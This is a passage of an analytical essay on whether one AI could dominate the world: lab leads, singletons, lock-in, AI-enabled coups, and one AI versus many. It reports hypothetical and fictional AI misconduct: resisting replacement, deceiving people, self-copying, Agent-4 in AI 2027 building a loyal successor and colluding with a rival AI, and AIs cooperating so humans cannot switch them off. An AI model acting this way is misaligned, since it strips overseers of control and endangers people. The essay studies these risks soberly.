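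How much this correction matters depends on how much progress is public. AI companies now publish little about how they build their best models. If most of the important ideas come from two or three companies, each speeds up its own secret research as the others speed up theirs, and the leader could keep its lead in months.

Kokotajlo also considered whether the other projects would unite against the leader. He expected this to be harder than organising a trade embargo, because AI research depends heavily on a few talented people who talk face to face. He added that a successful alliance would in effect be one more project, which could itself become dominant. That is true, but an alliance of many countries would spread control over more people than a single company would.

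### The record of leads and lags

The lead in AI has changed often so far. Naam, in *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, counted 14 changes in the most capable model on AI benchmarks in the 12 months before his March 2026 article, or about one every 26 days. The lead moved among four companies, and it changed four times in one four-week stretch in late 2025.

Naam also estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the best private ones. With a four-month doubling time, a three-month lag gives the ratio of 1.7 from the first example. In March he wrote that no company had yet shown that being ahead made its progress faster.

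These figures are strong evidence against a lasting lead in released products. They are weaker evidence against a lasting lead in the laboratory, because first place also depends on when each company releases its models. If four companies each released a new flagship model every three months and each release beat all earlier ones, the lead would change about 16 times a year even if one company was always ahead in the laboratory.

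Unreleased models already provide some evidence for this worry. Zvi sees little sign of a general acceleration in public models alone, apart from one jump with Anthropic's Mythos. The faster trend appears when METR's data on Anthropic's internal models are included. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result also came from a model unavailable outside the company.

The true lag of open models may therefore be longer than three months. If a company uses a new model internally for three months before selling it, an open model three months behind the public version is six months behind the company's newest model, and the ratio is 2.8 rather than 1.7. During those three months, only the company's researchers have the better model, which is the head start that the second step of Bostrom's argument requires.

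The group of serious competitors is also small. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts only five companies that have been able to spend the billions a leading model costs, and judges that three of them have spent the money without success. By its account, the other two, OpenAI and Anthropic, set the pace. With only two companies in front, one bad year, a merger or a government order could leave a single leader, even though prices and benchmarks fit Naam's description of the market as hyper-competitive.

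Newer events point to a close race among slightly more companies. Zvi reports in *AI #196*, written at Thanksgiving 2026, that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and that early users had been remarkably positive about Google's Gemini Neon. He also reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the most famous problems in mathematics, and that Google had begun producing proofs as well. That came about two months after OpenAI's announcement on Navier–Stokes. The problems differ, so the dates don't measure the lag exactly, but they suggest that OpenAI's rivals were months behind rather than years.

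### Whether the market favours one supplier

A company could also dominate without a technical lead if AI were a natural monopoly. Social networks and operating systems tend toward one or two winners because people want to be where their friends are or use the programs everyone else uses. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI*, argues that language models have no such network effects and that customers can switch between them with almost no effort or expense.

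Huge fixed costs, like network effects, can lead to monopoly, because a large supplier can spread them over more customers. Training a leading model costs the same whether it has a thousand customers or a billion. But running a popular model is expensive too. If a developer uses all its training hardware to serve customers, then in 90 days it will use as much computing as it did on a 90-day training run. These costs grow with every customer, so size is less of an advantage than it is for a company that sells ordinary software.

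Agents could also make switching suppliers harder than Naam expects. Switching has been easy so far because of how people have used AI. A customer who asks occasional questions can change supplier in a minute, but a hospital whose agents have learned its procedures, hold its passwords and work with its other software would have to test a replacement for months.

### A version that wins by spreading

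An AI doesn't need to be much better than its competitors to become dominant. It can spread because customers adopt it, developers build on it, or it copies itself.

Adoption follows the same arithmetic as natural selection. If a version runs 1% of all AI agents and its numbers grow 10% faster each month than everyone else's, it would run half of them in about four years. With a 50% advantage, it would take 11 months. But if a newer model overtook it after only 26 days, a 10% monthly advantage would have raised its share from 1% to just 1.08%.

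Software could make this much faster. Many businesses already use programs that send each task to a suitable model. If all those programs chose the same model, it could gain most of the market overnight and lose it just as quickly. Easy switching prevents a stable monopoly but allows a temporary one, during which a serious flaw in the favoured model could do damage.

In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020), the safety researcher Evan Hubinger expects the first generation of advanced AIs to have similar goals, so that either nearly all of them are aligned or nearly none are. He argues that training a model costs far more than running a copy, so once a capable model exists, other organisations have a strong reason to use or adapt it rather than start again. Rivals that do train their own will tend to imitate a method that has already worked.

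If he is right, counting companies overstates how many independent AIs there are. Similar models from five developers might cooperate easily, and together they could become something closer to a dominant system even if none of them pulled ahead. But they could also compete, because models with similar habits can still have different goals.

AI systems won't necessarily be similar either. RAND describes millions of models, agents and applications that spread faster than governments can track. It lists both diversification and easy copying among the properties that make AI powerful. Developers who adapt an open model for banking, medicine or fraud start from the same weights but train them for different purposes, and it makes less sense to call the results one version the more they retrain it.

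An AI that copies itself needs computers to run on, even though it doesn't need customers or developers to choose it. By the earlier estimate, renting chips for one copy of a large model costs $140,000 a year, so a copy that earned $280,000 a year could pay for itself and one more. If every copy did as well, their number would double each year, and a single escaped copy would take about 17 years to become 100,000. Stolen computing could speed this up greatly. Competition for the same online work would slow it down, because more copies would mean lower pay. A large developer can start 100,000 copies in a day, so self-copying looks like a slow route to dominance unless the AI can take over computers on a large scale.

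Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, treats all these routes as one process, natural selection, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Evolution needs only variation, a way for traits to pass to the next generation, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI meets all three conditions because companies produce many versions, developers keep the features that worked, and customers decide which versions get more use. AIs can evolve this way without wanting to survive, just as plants do.

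Hendrycks worries that competition will favour AIs that deceive people, gain influence and are hard to switch off. Some of this is plausible even if nobody intends it. The protests over GPT-4o, for example, gave companies a commercial reason to make their next models flattering too. But customers and regulators also select against bad traits. A bank won't knowingly keep an agent that lies about its accounts, so competition favours deception only where people fail to detect it.

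When the leading model changes every few weeks, selection is unlikely to make any single version dominant. It can act for much longer on traits that developers carry from one version to the next and from one company to another. Over many generations, a trait such as resisting replacement could spread to almost every AI in use, even as the models that share it keep competing for first place.

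## What a single dominant AI would imply

A dominant AI could be a coordinator, a best-selling model or a ruler. Any of them could do serious damage. People could replace a coordinator in minutes and a best-selling model in months, but a ruler might prevent them from replacing it.

A hospital might have forty agents that take their assignments from one running copy of an AI, the dominant instance. If that copy misreads the number of free beds, all forty act on the mistake, and ambulances arrive at a full ward even though the agents did their jobs. If the copy stops, the forty may have nothing to do. An attacker also has to fool only one agent instead of forty. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favour of spreading AI among many organisations, warns that a system with all its capability in one place attracts attacks and extortion.

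The hospital could keep a standby coordinator. If each fails on 1% of days, independently of the other, both fail on one day in 10,000. But if a garbled message from the ambulance service crashes the coordinator, a standby with the same weights will probably crash on it too, so a different model would be a better backup. Even with no backup, the staff can switch the coordinator off, correct the number of beds and start another copy. Being dominant gives an instance no special protection against being switched off, and even the leading coordinators of the July 2026 swarm couldn't keep themselves running.

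### One version everywhere

Suppose three agents check every large payment at a bank, and each misses 5% of frauds. If their misses are unrelated, all three miss about one in 8,000 frauds. If all three run on the same version of a dominant AI and miss the same frauds, one in 20 gets through.

The bank may not notice when copies fail together. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* explains that in such a failure, every agent reaches the same conclusion with high confidence and none raises an alarm. To a supervisor, this looks like three successful checks. If the bank's auditor and regulator use the same version of the AI, their checks will agree too.

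Dominance also helps a developer find and fix flaws. A flaw that appears once in a million uses will appear ten times a day in a version with ten million daily uses, but only once in a hundred days in a version with 10,000. The developer of the popular version hears about the flaw sooner and can repair every copy with one update. This works well for flaws that people can see, such as a crash or an absurd answer, but does little about a fraud that three agents have agreed to pass.

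Naam wants developers to "use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs", which requires several developers with different models. A company that had won the whole market would have to check its models with its own models. Still, customers can end a version's dominance as long as they can go back to an older version or pay someone to train a new one, even if that takes a year and a lot of money.

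### What a singleton could fix

A dominant AI would be a singleton, which no customer, rival or government could overrule. Bostrom thinks a good singleton could solve problems that independent powers can't.

Two countries may both prefer a world without some new weapon, but each fears being the one that lacks it, so both build it. A singleton could stop both from building it. Bostrom adds that arms races are expensive even when they don't end in war. AI companies can face a similar problem. Each might like to spend six more months on testing but worry that its rivals will overtake it in that time.

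The other gains Bostrom lists are more speculative. In Robin Hanson's model, competing space colonists use up resources racing to get ahead, and a singleton could restrain them. It could also change which traits competition rewards if evolution were leading to a terrible outcome. If people created a singleton before anyone had a decisive lead, it might share the benefits of new technology more fairly than whoever would otherwise have won.

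All these gains come from having one highest authority, so a democratic world republic could provide them too. A treaty with reliable inspections could end one arms race without changing anything else, which would be much less risky.

Trying to create a singleton could also start the war it was supposed to prevent. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* points out that several rival states have weapons that could destroy civilisation. If one of them believes that another is about to gain control of the world through AI, it has a reason to attack while it still can. Bostrom accepts that creating a singleton by force could be harmful, though he says the same of some attempts to prevent one.

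### One attempt at alignment

Today, outside pressures usually help correct a badly run state. Bostrom notes that its rivals may overtake it, its people may leave, and foreign inventions may reach it anyway. A more successful neighbour may also inspire its citizens to demand reform. A world under a bad singleton would have no neighbours, so "all the eggs are in one basket," as Bostrom puts it. He adds that a good singleton might deliberately keep different societies within it to reduce this danger.

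If the singleton is an AI, the outcome depends on its alignment. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, people could investigate what had gone wrong and change how they trained the next model. After a dominant system's first serious failure, there might be nobody able to do that. Developers could test the system thoroughly beforehand, but no test can fully reproduce a situation in which nobody can actually stop the AI.

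A single project may also be more likely to miss an AI that deceives it. According to *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, one organisation usually puts fewer resources into testing its own systems by attacking them than a whole field of competitors and outsiders would. The same essay warns that unlimited power would attract ruthless people, who are often good at winning contests for it.

### How long its rule could last

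The question of lock-in is whether a dominant AI would last or eventually fall, as Hitler's planned thousand-year Reich did after twelve years. According to *What is lock-in?*, the physicist Jess Riedel defined lock-in using Bostrom's concept of a singleton. Under this definition, an AGI singleton's values are locked in if they don't change over time.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines lock-in more broadly. An important feature of the future is locked in once far fewer outcomes remain likely for it than before. Human extinction would be an example, and so would colonists leaving for space in many directions, if that made it impossible to coordinate them again.

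They go through the reasons why governments have fallen in the past and argue that AGI could remove each one.

| Why governments have fallen | Why an AI-run world government might not |
|---|---|
| Other states invaded, or set a tempting example | There are no other states |
| Leaders aged and died | The AI keeps copies of itself in many places |
| New technology favoured people with different values | The government is too far ahead for any newcomer to catch up |
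| Soldiers and officials rebelled, or let others rebel | AIs that share the government's goals do those jobs |

The second row may matter less than it seems. The paper mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg that found the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age. A dictator who didn't age would still face threats from foreign armies and his own guards.

Storing the government's values would be fairly easy. An AI government could store an entire mind and ask it about each new case, whereas nobody can ask the writers of the Bible about a modern moral dilemma. It could also protect the data by keeping several copies and using the majority value for each bit. If each copy of a bit has an independent 1% chance of damage between repairs, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of eleven is wrong about one time in 2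 billion.

It's harder to make sure that the AIs in charge keep following the stored values, because they have to learn about the world to govern it, and what they learn might change what they want. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting fresh copies of the original AI for important decisions. Each copy would receive the facts in a different order, and any disagreement between them would be a warning. If some argument reliably changed the copies' minds, the government could keep all its AIs away from that argument. In the extreme case, it could stop philosophy and technology altogether. Even muddled values could last this way, because nobody would be allowed to discover what was wrong with them.

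Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, but are less sure about keeping AIs loyal. Unless aliens interfere, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They argue that this is feasible, not that anyone will do it. They note that a society with a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year will probably enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance over a thousand years is 63%.

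In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on the blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest points in his own case for the importance of this century, and describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues are much more thorough, but a few thousand years of human history can't establish what would happen over a trillion years. Their argument is more convincing over a century or two, because a government with no foreign enemies and no human soldiers would already be free of two things that have brought down many tyrannies.

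Lock-in isn't necessarily bad. People might want to make basic human rights permanent, or create institutions that only a democratic vote can change. But whoever controlled the AI might decide for them what to lock in.

### Who would give the orders

An AI that does exactly what its owner wants can still endanger almost everyone. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Until now, taking over a country has required many soldiers and officials to help, or at least to stand aside. If a plot needs 500 people and each has an independent 1% chance of informing on it, it stays secret less than 1% of the time. If AIs do most of the work and the plot needs only five people, it stays secret about 95% of the time.

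The researchers describe three ways this could come about. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AIs loyal to him personally. A developer could build a secret loyalty into a model that other people then use, perhaps including the army. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. A secret loyalty would be especially dangerous in a dominant AI, because it would reach every ministry that used the model.

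Kokotajlo expects the same problem if AI companies build superintelligence and keep control of it. In September 2026 he told Epoch TV that "whoever controls this army of superintelligences would be able to control the country", as Burg and Jekielek report. He doesn't think nationalising the companies would solve this, since the power would pass to the president.

Calling an AI "aligned" without saying with whom hides this problem. An AI that faithfully serves its developer may be aligned in the developer's sense and still be a disaster for the rest of humanity. So even a complete technical solution to alignment would not settle who gets to set a dominant system's goals.

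Attempting a coup with AI might also make an AI takeover more likely. In a comment on the coup paper, a reader argues that people who ask an AI to seize power for them have to trust it, because they can't easily use other humans to control it meanwhile. If the AI is misaligned, it could seize power for itself.

Davidson and colleagues recommend training AIs to refuse to help with coups, checking models for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems. Refusals will protect people only if the plotters can't retrain the model. Shared access is probably more robust, because it gives potential victims the means to resist. It also makes a dominant system less likely to emerge.

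### Whether the copies would stay united

A dominant system would probably run as a great many copies, which might eventually disagree. In July 2026, agents with identical weights still put their own tasks first and had to persuade each other to make sacrifices. Finnveden and colleagues see a similar problem with digital copies of a human brain. If the original person wanted to be happy, each copy would want its own happiness, so two copies could become enemies. AIs that all wanted the same state of the world would have less reason to fight, but developers would have to give them such goals.

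Copies of a single dominant AI could still come to disagree because of their different experiences. If one copy runs Brazil's power grid for ten years while another polices fishing in the Pacific, they may end up interpreting the same instruction to protect human welfare differently. The system could reset both to their original state every month, but then neither would remember much about its job. As a compromise, experienced copies could do the work while freshly reset copies supervise them.

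Another way to keep the copies consistent is to have one central copy interpret the goals and the others ask it about unclear cases. But this brings back a dominant instance, whose mistakes affect everyone. Finnveden and colleagues suggest having several central interpreters, which would resolve their disagreements before anyone acted on the answer.

Consulting the central AI also becomes impractical over long distances. A colony at the nearest star would wait more than eight years for an answer, so over thousands of years it might start to interpret its goals differently.

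If the copies drifted apart, the singleton would become several rival AIs. People might benefit if the rivals competed for their support, but they could also be caught in a war between AIs that had started with the same knowledge and weapons.

### One AI or ten

Whether people are safer with one powerful AI or several depends partly on probability. In a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one AGI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that the winner is aligned, whereas if there are many, about 10% of them should be.

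With ten AIs whose chances are independent, the probability that at least one is aligned is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

This looks far better than 10%, but at least one of the ten is almost certainly misaligned. Ten copies of one model are no more likely to include an aligned AI than a single copy is, because either all of them are aligned or none are.

| AIs | At least one aligned | At least one misaligned |
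|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 90% |
| Ten copies of one model | 10% | 90% |
| Ten partly independent models | 38% | 95% |
| Ten fully independent models | 65% | Over 99.99999% |

The third row assumes an even chance that all ten models succeed or fail together, perhaps because their developers all used the same training method. Otherwise, each model succeeds or fails independently. Real companies copy one another's methods and train on much of the same text, so this row is probably more realistic than the last.

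In all three cases with ten AIs, one AI is aligned on average. Independence makes two outcomes less likely: that none are aligned and that all ten are. Whether this is good for people depends on how many aligned AIs it takes to restrain the others.

| Aligned AIs needed, out of ten | Chance of having enough, if all are independent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion |

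If one or two aligned AIs are enough, ten independent AIs are safer than one. If it takes three, a single AI with a 10% chance of being aligned is safer. In the last row, any misaligned AI can destroy everyone, whatever the others do.

With more AIs, chance plays a smaller part. Out of a hundred independent AIs, about ten will be aligned. If five are enough to protect people, the chance of having enough is about 98%, but if it takes twenty, the chance is about 0.2%. A large population therefore makes the outcome close to certain, and the balance between attack and defence decides which outcome it is.

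If each AI had a 10% chance of being misaligned, a single AI would be safe 90% of the time. Ten independent AIs would be safe 99.8% of the time if people needed a majority of them on their side, but only 35% of the time if any misaligned AI could destroy everyone. The 10% is only an illustration, and nobody knows the real figure. Better alignment would help in every case, but it wouldn't settle whether one AI or many would be safer.

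Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's discussion of computer security helps explain why it's hard to say how many aligned AIs would be enough. Suppose a program has 20 equally hidden flaws. An attacker who finds one has a 5% chance of being blocked if the defender has repaired one, and a 95% chance if the defender has repaired 19. Attackers therefore have the advantage when both sides invest little, and defenders may have it when both invest a lot. Naam similarly expects defenders of software to win in the long run, but attackers to do well until the defences are in place. Defence may be harder in biology, because a pathogen can spread faster than people can make and distribute a vaccine.

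Naam says he would reconsider his preference for many AIs if he believed a single AI model could pose a material risk of extinction. That case corresponds to the row of the table where all ten AIs have to be aligned. People who want a few tightly controlled models and people who want many may therefore agree about the arithmetic but disagree about how much damage one bad AI could do.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world with many AIs. They argue that even if most were misaligned, humans could have some influence as part of a coalition, as small states do in international politics. Small states usually have something to offer, such as a port or a vote. People could offer their labour while AIs needed them to run power stations and chip factories, but it's less clear what they could offer after that.

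The philosophers also see drawbacks to having many AIs. A more varied population of AIs may be harder to align, because a method that works on one design may fail on another. More projects would also make it harder for humanity to decide not to build such AIs at all, or to find and disable a dangerous one. A long war between AIs could kill many people even if none of the AIs were hostile to humans.

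### How a world of many AIs could go wrong

People could lose control without any AI becoming dominant or attacking anyone. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch tells several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it.

In one scenario, companies put AI in charge because automated companies make deals faster. Before long, these companies trade mainly with each other. Some supply materials and electricity, others build whatever the rest need, and together they form a "production web" that can run without anyone outside it. By the time people are sure it no longer serves them, they depend on it too much to stop it. The web gradually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

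It isn't obvious why this would happen if each company's AI did what its owners wanted, since owners who were running out of water could tell their AI to secure some. Critch argues that competition makes owners give up control gradually. A board that discusses every major decision with its AI chief executive loses business to boards that don't, so it tells the AI to stop asking. All the boards would prefer a slower pace, but any board that slowed down alone would lose business. The AI may even warn them that it will serve them less well without these discussions.

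Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues in much the same way whichever agents carry out its parts. Wars and economies are his most obvious examples. If one company in the web became more considerate, a less considerate one would take its customers, so aligning the companies' AIs one at a time might not be enough.

The story assumes that looking after people costs enough to affect who wins. But in an economy many times larger than today's, feeding everyone would take a tiny share of output, and governments could require every company to contribute. Critch thinks the cost could still matter early on, when companies that pursue only growth might quickly outcompete the rest. Much depends on whether governments would act in time.

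*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy and the state even if no AI was openly hostile and no single breakthrough took place. Economies have needed workers, and states have needed taxpayers and soldiers, which has given both a reason to treat people reasonably well. That reason weakens as AI takes over these roles. Some oil states are a partial precedent, since a government that lives on oil revenue can ignore its citizens more easily than one that lives on their taxes.

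*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this gradual loss of control as a multi-agent risk, because no one agent or event causes it. It traces a path in which AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford what they need to survive. Since there is no single faulty system to repair, much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's basic needs. People who lost their jobs could still eat if they received a share of what the machines produced, but they would depend on whoever paid it out.

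*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. A recession, a war or strict regulation could interrupt it and give people more time to notice what they were losing. A slow decline gives them more chances to respond than a sudden takeover would, although the danger may never be obvious enough on any one day to make them act.

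A good singleton or a binding agreement among governments could stop the production web by imposing the slower pace that every board wanted. If there are many AIs, though, they might reach agreements that leave people out. In the example of ten independent AIs, nine are misaligned on average. They may all want different things, but each would be freer to pursue its goals if humans couldn't switch it off, which gives them a reason to cooperate.

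### AI 2027

The best-known story about such an agreement is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By late 2027 it has hundreds of thousands of copies of a model called Agent-4, which work together closely and pursue their own goals instead of the company's. When researchers find evidence of this, the company has to decide whether to carry on, and the story gives a different ending for each choice.

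In one ending, the company carries on. Agent-4 designs its successor to be loyal to Agent-4, and the successor becomes indispensable to the American government. China has a misaligned AI of its own. The two AIs agree to replace themselves with a jointly designed system. Both governments believe this system will keep the peace, but it serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals, and a few years later it kills almost everyone.

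In the other ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down and builds AIs whose reasoning people can follow. Humanity survives, but a small committee controls the most powerful AI in the world. China's AI is still misaligned, and the American AI makes a deal with it in this ending too.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give reasons to doubt that rival AIs could make such bargains. Drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, they argue that each side has secrets and a motive to lie about its strength. The side that is ahead also can't credibly promise not to attack later, when its lead may be even greater, so the weaker side gains little by making concessions. The rivals might get round this by jointly designing a successor. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that human governments could do something similar by building AIs to enforce a compromise and giving them the military power to do it. Such an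 arrangement would work only if each side could check that the other had not secretly tampered with the new AI.

The scenario also assumes that copies of Agent-4 coordinate far more smoothly than the agents of July 2026 did. That assumption may be reasonable for a more capable model, but the story can't be evidence for it, because the copies' behavior is invented.

A scenario like this can show that a series of events makes sense from month to month, and it can show where people might still change course. It can also make a vague worry specific enough to debate. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Alexander told Patel that after more than ten years of thinking about AI, he understood the worry about an arms race with China much better after reading a concrete story about one.

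A story about a single dominant AI can't show how likely its events are. Every step has to come true, so added detail makes the story more vivid but less probable. But a low probability for one story is not much comfort, since many other series of events could lead to a similar end.

Alexander and Kokotajlo don't claim much certainty for their scenario. Alexander said that "the median outcome for a forecast like this is being totally humiliated". He took some encouragement from *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 forecast by Kokotajlo that both think held up well. But Kokotajlo deleted its last chapter before publication because it reached 2027, when AI began to automate its own development, and he found that too confusing and uncertain to predict. His good record therefore covers only the years before the stage of the scenario when an AI might come to dominate.
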